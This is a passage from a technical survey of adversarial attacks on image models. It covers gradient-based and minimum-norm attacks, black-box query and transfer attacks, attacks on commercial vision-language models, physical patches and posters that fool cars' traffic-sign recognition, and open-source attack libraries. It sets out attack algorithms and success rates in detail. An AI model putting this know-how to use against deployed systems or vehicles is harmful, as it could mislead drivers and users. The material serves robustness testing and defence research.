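where z_i is the score of class i, p_i is its probability and y is the correct class. If the model is extremely confident, p_y is nearly 1 and every other p_i is nearly 0, so the whole gradient vanishes. Multiplying the earlier cat photograph's scores of 4, 3 and 1 by 1,000 does not change the answer, but the probability of "dog" becomes about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for the computer to represent. The gradient comes out as exactly zero, and the attack does not move.

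The other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to be immune to such rescaling:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the cat it is −(4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = −1/3, with or without the factor of 1,000. It becomes positive when the model misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein showed this problem on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

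Croce and Hein also compared the two attacks on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the PGD variant that was most often the strongest, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Negative margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
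| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On these averages, the loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by about 5.5 points, while switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by 1 to 2 points. The negative margin did about as well as DLR on average but failed more badly on particular networks.

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, where an extreme fixed step size of 2ε worked best.

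### DeepFool

The attacks above need a budget, whereas DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. It looks directly for the nearest point, in ℓ2 distance, on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe its method as pretending that the network is linear, solving that simpler problem exactly, stepping towards the solution and repeating until the model errs. With two classes, the step is

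δ = −m(x) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂²

This is the shortest move that would bring the margin to zero if the slopes never changed.

In the two-pixel case, with no limit on the changes, DeepFool's first step leads to (1.18, 0.29). The margin there would be zero if the model were linear, but it is 0.14. The second step leads to (1.36, 0.06), where the margin is −0.02, and DeepFool stops. Its perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1.36. The nearest point on the boundary is at about (0.94, −0.45), which is 1.04 away, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by about 30%.

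DeepFool fails in this way because it stops as soon as it crosses the boundary and never looks for a closer crossing. It is fast and found smaller perturbations than the 2013 L-BFGS attack, but an evaluator who relied on it would overestimate the model's robustness.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept searching after the first success. They combined the distance and the requirement of an error in one objective:

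minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

Their attack is targeted at a chosen wrong class t, and f measures how far that class is from winning:

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ)

When κ is 0, f is zero once the target class has the highest score, and from then on the search only shortens the perturbation. A larger κ makes the search keep increasing the target class's lead over the next highest score until that lead reaches κ.

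The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can disrupt optimizers that rely on earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Since tanh(w) is always between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid.

If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. If c is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target class and changes the image more than necessary. When c was above 1, the attack always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image.

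They also compared seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST examples. With randomly chosen target classes, the version based on the difference between scores always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. A version based on cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average distance was 25% larger, at 4.35. The attack succeeded only 44% of the time when they used the difference between probabilities instead.

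Probabilities hardly change near a confidently classified image but change very quickly near the boundary. For the cross-entropy version, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

Perturbations this small may also stop working when the attacker rounds the pixel values to whole numbers for storage. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time, which always worked in their tests.

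The attack's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, and used 400,000 queries per image. The search can also end in a local minimum. To reduce that risk, they restart it from random points that are no farther from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

### Attacks that adjust the distance as they go

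Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the repeated searches over c. The DDN attack, from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), treats the direction of the perturbation and its length as separate problems. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Divide the gradient by its ℓ2 length and add a small multiple of the result to δ, which turns δ towards a more damaging direction.
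2. Multiply the target length ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the model, or by 1 + γ if it does not.
3. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε.

With γ = 0.05, if a perturbation of length 1.00 succeeds, the next target length is 0.95, and if it fails, the next is 1.05. The image moves back and forth across the boundary while the perturbation's direction improves, and the attack returns the shortest perturbation that worked. Like the other attacks, it uses only local gradients, so it can end at a part of the boundary that is not the closest.

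The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this approach to all four norms. According to Scionis and colleagues, FMN stores the best perturbation so far, shrinks the allowed radius towards that perturbation's size after a success and expands the radius after a failure. These adjustments get smaller as the search goes on.

Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives a good first guess for the radius. For an ℓ∞ attack, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. In the two-pixel case, this gives 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 1. The true smallest ℓ∞ perturbation raises a and lowers b by about 0.80, so the guess is close enough to start from.

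Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), which Matyasko and Chau published in 2021, uses a weighted objective like Carlini and Wagner's but adjusts the weight during the search. PDPGD raises the weight on misclassification while the model still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the model misclassifies it, so it needs no outer search over c.

The "proximal" in PDPGD's name refers to how the attack reduces the norm. The ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms have sharp corners at zero, where a gradient is of little use, so the attack applies an exact shrinking rule after each step. For ℓ1, the rule reduces the size of every change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.02, changes of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.01 become 0.08, −0.03 and 0.

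### Changing as few values as possible

The ℓ0 norm is the hardest for gradient methods because it only counts changes. Making a change slightly smaller has no effect on the count until the change reaches exactly zero, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

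The attack approximates the number of changed input values with a sum in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It divides this sum by the total number of input values, adds a loss, and minimizes the result. The loss is zero when the model misclassifies the input and equals the margin plus 1 when the model is right. Because the divided sum never exceeds 1, the attack doesn't need a weight c to balance the two terms.

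Each iteration of σ-zero goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest component.
2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1, and clip the pixels to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01 · η if the model now errs, which removes more changes, or lower it by the same amount if the model is right.
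6. Save the perturbation if it works and changes fewer values than any before it.

The threshold in step 3 is essential. When Cinà and colleagues used only the smooth count, the attack altered every input value slightly, because tiny changes barely raised the count. With the threshold, σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 values to fool one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. FMN, which has no special treatment for ℓ0, needed 26. PDPGD needed 63, and Cinà and colleagues attribute its weakness to smooth approximations of ℓ0 that leave the smallest changes just above zero.

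The attack counts each colour value separately, so altering the red, green and blue of one pixel counts as three changes. It is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, which is NP-hard to compute.

### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one

A tester can also find a smallest perturbation by repeating a fixed-budget attack with different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, starts ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 1/255. It doubles the budget after each failure, or halves it after each success, until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then narrows the gap between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint.

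For example, suppose that the smallest adversarial perturbation for an image is 5.3/255, and that the attack always succeeds when the budget allows it. The ten runs then go like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget × 255 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |
| Model errs | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

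The answer is 5.3125/255, which is very close to the true value. However, AttackBench allows only 2,000 queries per image, so each of the ten runs gets about 200 queries, or 100 gradient steps. If a run misses an existing adversarial example because it has too few steps, the search moves to larger budgets and may return too large a distance. Repeating a weak attack at different budgets also doesn't make it strong. In the two-pixel case, FGSM fails at every budget up to 1, so the search would find nothing in that range.

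Auto-PGD with this search did about as well as attacks built to minimize the norm. Scionis and colleagues later developed APGDmin, a version that doesn't need separate runs. It sets its first radius from the margin and the gradient, as described above, and then adjusts the radius during the run as FMN does. It also scales the step size with the radius. At checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example.

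### What strong attacks have in common

In the AttackBench tests, nearly all the best attacks normalized the gradient, either by dividing it by its size or by keeping only the sign of each component. The length of each step then depends only on the chosen step size. Without normalization, an attack would hardly move where the network is confident and overshoot near the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner found with cross-entropy.

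None of the attacks that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size. Large early steps let a search cross the allowed region, but they also overshoot narrow stretches of boundary, so the steps have to shrink. Momentum and more elaborate optimizers seemed to matter less, since only some of the best attacks used them.

Random restarts become more useful as the number of queries allowed per image grows. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide queries among several ℓ∞ attacks to get as close as possible to the best known perturbations. With 4,000 queries per image, the algorithm assigned 1,800 to random restarts. With 12,000, it assigned them 8,700, because longer runs from the same starting point had stopped finding smaller perturbations. For ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks, it also assigned thousands of queries to runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

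All these attacks depend on informative gradients. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench had a defense that obscures its gradients. On that network, the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool achieved only 0.9% of the average reduction in accuracy across budgets that all the attacks achieved together, while one implementation of Auto-PGD achieved 95.8%. Testing this network with DeepFool alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

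### How small the perturbations are

For undefended networks, the smallest perturbations can be close to the finest change an image file can store. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value, a change of 1/255.

The robustness curves in AttackBench show how much adversarial training increases these distances. The table gives the approximate largest budget on each plot. The undefended CIFAR-10 network is the one ranked last on RobustBench.

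| Norm | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 35 | 140 | 250 | 1,750 |
| ℓ1 | 7 | 40 | 70 | 1,000 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 16 |
| ℓ∞ | 3.6/255 | 64/255 | 1.3/255 | 26/255 |

The plots extend far enough to include unusually resistant images, so a typical image needs a much smaller change. We can estimate the median from the results of Scionis and colleagues, who tested each network on 1,000 images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 51% at 8/255, so its median smallest perturbation was just above 8/255. An ImageNet network had about 51% at 4/255, so its median was just above 4/255. The strongest CIFAR-10 networks in the study classified about 68% of images correctly at 8/255, so their medians were larger.

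Sparse attacks can fool even defended networks by changing very few values. In the σ-zero experiments, the median number of values changed on CIFAR-10 was 11 for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 15 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 20 and 32 for two trained against ℓ1 attacks. On ImageNet, where an image has about 150,000 values, the median was 5 for an undefended ResNet-18 and 3, 13 and 23 for three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Images that a network already misclassifies count as zero and lower its median, so the defended network with a median of 3 may not be easier to fool than the ResNet-18 on images it classifies correctly.

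## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks through a camera

Black-box attackers cannot compute the gradients that the attacks in the previous section rely on, but they have three substitutes:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | another model that resembles the target | none |
| Score-based search | the target's score for every class | tens to thousands |
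| Label-only search | the target's winning label | about a thousand to tens of thousands |

A query here is one picture sent to the target model.

### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and submits the resulting image to the target. This works to the extent that both models respond to the same patterns. The substitute can be a public model, or the attacker can train one on the target's answers. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) credit the second method to Papernot and colleagues. Attackers often use several substitutes, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model.

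Transfer is often weak when the substitute and target models differ and the budget is small. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang and colleagues tested three recent transfer attacks with a budget of 4/255. The attacks fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 8% to 12% of images and an undefended ImageNet network on 8% to 20%. One attack, DeCoWA, succeeded on 70.5% of the CIFAR-10 images when the target itself served as the substitute, so the mismatch between the two models caused most of its failures.

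GreedyPixel combines a substitute with queries. It uses the substitute's gradient only to decide which pixels to try first. At each pixel, it tests all eight ways of shifting the red, green and blue values by +4/255 or −4/255, and keeps the best one if it lowers the target's margin. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image, with an average of 1,997 queries. On ImageNet it succeeded on only 60.0% of images, because the limit of 20,000 queries covers just 2,500 pixels. SQBA, which also combines a substitute with queries, fooled the CIFAR-10 network on only 13.0% of images after an average of 17,418 queries.

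### Searching with the model's scores

If the target returns its scores, the attacker can calculate the margin and lower it by trial and error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this with random squares. The ℓ∞ version goes as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by ε at random.
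2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square, replacing the earlier perturbation there. Clip the values to the valid range.
4. Submit the picture and compute the margin.
5. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise. Go back to step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD shrinks its steps. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and each covers 5% of the image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and then four more times, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

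Changing square blocks of pixels works well against networks whose first layer passes small square filters over the picture. A filter responds most strongly when the attacker has changed every pixel it covers, and a square block contains more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. A 6 by 6 block contains 16 positions for a 3 by 3 filter, while a 3 by 12 block contains 10. In tests on a ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

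Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three undefended ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and a limit of 10,000 queries. Their query counts include only successful attacks.

| Network | Attack failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The budget is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, which makes the attack easier. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the attack failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3 and needed an average of 1,100 queries for the rest.

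Square Attack is also useful to testers with full access to the model, because uninformative gradients do not affect it. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack.

### Searching with labels alone

A service that returns only a label gives the attacker less information, because most small changes to an image don't change its label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

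Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, takes random steps that bring the picture closer to the original. It keeps a step if the model still misclassifies the picture and discards it otherwise. HopSkipJump makes use of both outcomes. It repeats three stages:

1. Use a binary search between the misclassified picture and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
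2. Submit B copies of that point, each with a different small random change u. Average the changes, counting each one as +u if the model errs and as −u if it does not.
3. Move in the direction of that average, which leads away from the correct class. Halve the step until the model misclassifies the new picture.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the model misclassifies it when either value rises a little but not when either falls. The attack keeps the changes that cause an error, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and reverses the signs of those that don't, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average of the four results is (0.5, 0.5), so the attack raises both pixels. With thousands of pixels, the estimate needs many more samples. Chen and colleagues use 100 in the first round and increase the number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so the 25th round uses 500.

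The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original for 100 ImageNet pictures and an undefended ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, one chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

For comparison, the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached an average distance of 0.96 when forcing a chosen class. After 20,000 queries, an attacker who sees only labels can thus cause a wrong answer with a very small perturbation, but forcing a particular answer still takes a much larger one. Smaller images need fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump got roughly 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original image after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000.

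A provider's rate limits matter because of these query counts. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 73 queries take less than three seconds and 20,000 take about 11 minutes. Attacking 1,000 pictures with 20,000 queries each would take nearly eight days, and the attacker may have to pay for every query. With a limit of 100 requests a day, a single 20,000-query attack would take 200 days. Providers can also watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures. Neither measure does much against a transfer attack, which may need only one submission.

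### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a model on many different images. To find one, the attacker averages the loss over a collection of N images:

maximize (1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

PGD can search for a universal perturbation by using the average gradient over a batch of images at each step. At the same budget, a universal perturbation can't raise the loss on a given image more than the best perturbation made for that image. But once the attacker has computed it, they can add it to new images without further computation or queries.

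Square Attack begins by adding random stripes to each image, drawn without any information about that image. Its median of one query for VGG-16 means that these stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Each image had its own stripes, so this was not one universal perturbation, but it shows that a perturbation may need to depend very little on the picture.

Universal perturbations also exist for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes one that an attacker can add to scenes of any size. Cai and colleagues designed it to transfer between object detectors.

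### Commercial systems that describe images

Many recent transfer attacks use CLIP, a family of public models that turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), adversarial examples made on one CLIP model disrupted the matching of pictures with captions about 84% of the time on a CLIP model with a different design, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF, a model from another family.

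Much larger commercial models are also vulnerable. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called O-Attack on 24 models that answer questions about pictures. O-Attack alters a source picture so that three CLIP models place it close to an unrelated target picture and that picture's caption, and far from the source's own caption. The attack never queries the commercial model.

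Earlier attacks compared only the final outputs of the CLIP models, which can produce a perturbation that works on those models and few others. O-Attack also compares several late layers. It crops the pictures at random, switches off random parts of the substitutes and penalizes perturbations that work much better on one substitute than on another.

Nie and colleagues had each commercial model describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. With a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on 77.2% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 81.6% against Claude 4.6 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. The average over ten commercial models was 77.1%, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks that used the same substitutes.

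These rates are much higher than those in the *GreedyPixel* experiments, even though the attacker has to produce a particular wrong description. One reason is the budget of 16/255, which is four times as large. Across six of the commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The threshold of 0.5 also accepts partly matching descriptions, but it does not seem to produce many accidental successes, because the weakest attack in the comparison scored only 0.6%.

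The altered pictures also led models to answer specific questions wrongly. On a set of 300 pictures, the average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. The attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning.

Older commercial models showed a similar weakness. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes attacks on how a model perceives chosen objects in a picture. Perturbations of up to 16/255, made using four public models, also worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. However, success rates for the paper's two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target.

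### From pixel values to printed patterns

All the attackers described so far submit a digital file, so the model receives the pixel values they chose. An attacker who prints a pattern for a camera to capture has much less control over those values. The printer shifts the colours, sunlight and shade change the brightness, and an angled view distorts the shape.

Distance weakens fine patterns in particular. Suppose the attacker raises some pixels by 8 and lowers their neighbours by 8. From farther away, each camera pixel covers several printed ones and records roughly their average. If it covers a 4 by 4 block of printed pixels whose changes have random signs, the typical change shrinks from 8 to 8/√16 = 2. If the signs alternate perfectly, the changes cancel completely.

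Attackers deal with this by optimizing over random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. They look for a pattern that works on average after a random change T of size, angle, position or lighting:

maximize the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random T

At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes a gradient through each one and updates the pattern using the average gradient. Suppose pattern A gives margins of −1, +2 and +2 at three distances, while pattern B gives −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Optimizing for the first distance alone would favour A, even though it fools the model only at that distance. Averaging over all three favours B, which fools the model at every distance.

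Gupta and Passerone describe an early use of the method, ShapeShifter, which altered stop signs so that an object detector mistook them for other objects. A detector finds and labels each object in a scene, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label.

The method takes more computation because every step needs many transformed copies, and it covers only the conditions the attacker thought to simulate. Results from small test prints can also be hard to apply to roads. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of signs at several distances and angles, but on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign.

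### Patches, stickers and real cars

An adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, can be conspicuous and have any colours, but it covers only part of the scene. A camera can capture its large shapes better than faint noise spread over the whole picture. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, a method for altering real road signs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) classes RP2 as a white-box attack and notes that it can make a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

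For several years, researchers tested such attacks mostly on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the first larger test on cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands. Two recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign.

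The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use patches to hide a sign from the detector. They made one version of each patch using the detector YOLO v5 and another using Faster R-CNN. In total, they tested 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times in sunny weather on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

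The cars recognized every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations fooled a car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both fooled the same car's stop-sign function in all three runs. One was RP2, whose original paper reported a transfer rate of 18.9%. FTE never worked, although its reported transfer rate was 89.8%. Transfer rates between academic models were therefore of little use for predicting which attack would fool which car.

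Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed every time the camera has a chance to recognize it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability f at each of m independent chances, the two success rates are:

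hiding: fᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and five chances, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, and one that makes a sign appear succeeds 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements on academic detectors. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of camera frames on average, but in only 10.0% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Allowing for the car's memory reduced RP2's estimated success rate to 6.6%, even with white-box access. When they transferred SIB to six other detectors, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear.

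However, sign memory cannot explain all of the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

The test may also understate the danger in traffic. The cars drove at 5 mph, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 mph. A slow approach gives the camera more chances to recognize the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They did not test attacks that make a system mistake one sign for another, which was RP2's best-known effect.

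A later experiment supports the prediction that making a detector report a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or logos but are detected as signs. The method, DiffSign, guides the generator with a detector's score and discourages readable text such as "STOP". The researchers tested a false 5 km/h speed limit on one commercial car and a false "Children Crossing" sign on another, driving past each poster ten times per position. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

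DiffSign transferred much better between detectors than SIB, which optimizes individual pixels. In a digital test with random sizes and rotations, SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for, but less than 5% on most others. Over eight detectors, SIB averaged 17.0% and DiffSign averaged 82.7%. But DiffSign's posters are less stealthy than a small perturbation. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

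Attackers can also change the light instead of the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Another used flickering LEDs, which produce stripes in the camera's image that people at the scene do not see. A third used reflective patches that are visible to the camera only when headlights shine on them at night.

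Gupta and Passerone rate cameras among the easiest vehicle sensors to attack, since a printed patch in view of the camera may be enough, whereas lidar may require a calibrated laser. They add that an attacker can cheaply reuse a physical pattern at many locations. These ratings concern the access and equipment an attacker needs, so they are compatible with the low success rate that Wang and colleagues measured for hiding signs. The effect on driving also depends on how the car combines data from its sensors. If it merges the data early, a camera error can spread to the combined picture of the scene, whereas separate decisions from each sensor are easier to check against one another.

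## The open-source attack libraries and how well they work

Most testers run the attacks described above from open-source libraries instead of writing their own code. However, two libraries can give very different results for the same attack on the same model, and some of the best-known ones have had no updates for years.

### The main libraries

CleverHans, which dates from 2016, benchmarks how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples. It is named after a horse that seemed to answer questions correctly but could not do so without seeing people's faces. Its early maintainers included Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and Nicolas Papernot. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto later took over. The last major version, 4.0.0, came out in July 2021, according to Snyk's *cleverhans* page. It works with PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and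 JAX, which are frameworks for building neural networks.

A research group in Tübingen, Germany, first released Foolbox in 2017. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much faster third version for the same three frameworks. Foolbox contains only attacks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page, its developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 as the versions they test with. Both are several years old.

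IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library for attacking and defending models, including decision trees and other models that are not neural networks. IBM Research's post *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that support for these other models was meant especially for businesses, whose data are often in tables. ART also covers poisoned training data, model theft and attacks on privacy. IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch in 2020.

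Three smaller libraries work only with PyTorch. Torchattacks (Kim, 2020) is a collection of attacks. DeepRobust (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) includes both attacks and defenses. Adversarial Library (Rony and Ben Ayed, 2026) contains attacks and related tools.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, checked 28 tools on 21 January 2026. They counted a tool as active if its main branch had changed in the previous 180 days. Only five tools were active, including just one of the libraries above, ART. The table also includes Counterfit, a Microsoft tool.

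| Tool | First code | Last change | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | 18 | 1 |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | 55 | 0 |
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | 74 | 37 |
| Torchattacks | 2019 | 2023 | 34 | 0 |
| DeepRobust | 2019 | 2025 | 19 | 12 |
| Counterfit | 2021 | 2025 | 82 | 0 |

Adversarial Library was not in the study, but its developers released version 0.2.7 on 30 May 2026, so it is still maintained. Foolbox's status is less certain, because the change to its repository that Ecosyste.ms records on 3 December 2025 may have been outside the main branch. An inactive library may still work well, but the frameworks it depends on keep changing. Owotogbe and colleagues give two estimates of how long a typical tool stays active, 2.9 and 3.4 years.

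Attack counts are only a rough guide because people count variants differently. Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, counted 60 attacks in ART, 31 in Foolbox and 8 in CleverHans. They also timed 20-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 training images, which took 11.0 minutes with ART, 3.9 with CleverHans, 3.7 with Foolbox and 3.5 with the competing toolkit they were presenting.

Actively maintained libraries can still have security flaws. *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published in May 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1. A component for running evaluations on the Kubeflow platform can execute code hidden in the model files it loads, so an attacker who can replace the model file can take control of the machine that tests it.

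### Platforms built around the libraries

Counterfit is a command-line tool for security assessments. It can offer 82 attacks after only 64 commits because it draws on attacks from other libraries.

Armory came out of a research program on adversarial attacks at DARPA, the US defense research agency. The tester writes a configuration file that names the dataset, model, attack and defense. Armory runs the evaluation inside a container, an isolated software environment that other teams can recreate. Armory takes many of its attacks from ART.

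The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 of its test platform, Dioptra, in 2024. Testers use Dioptra to assemble experiments from models, datasets, attacks and defenses, through a web page or from their own programs. Dioptra records the settings and results of each run so that testers can repeat it or compare it with others. The strength of a test depends on the attack code the tester supplies.

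Auto-ART is a newer attempt to automate the whole process. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a framework with more than 50 attacks, some of them aimed at language models. Before running any attack, it computes a quick score from the network's last internal layer:

score = (distance between classes − spread within classes) / distance between classes

If class centres are on average 10 apart and images lie on average 3 from their own class's centre, the score is 0.7. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the score put only 3 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. It took about 12 seconds per network, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. The score uses only unaltered images, so it can help a tester decide which models to examine first but cannot replace an attack.

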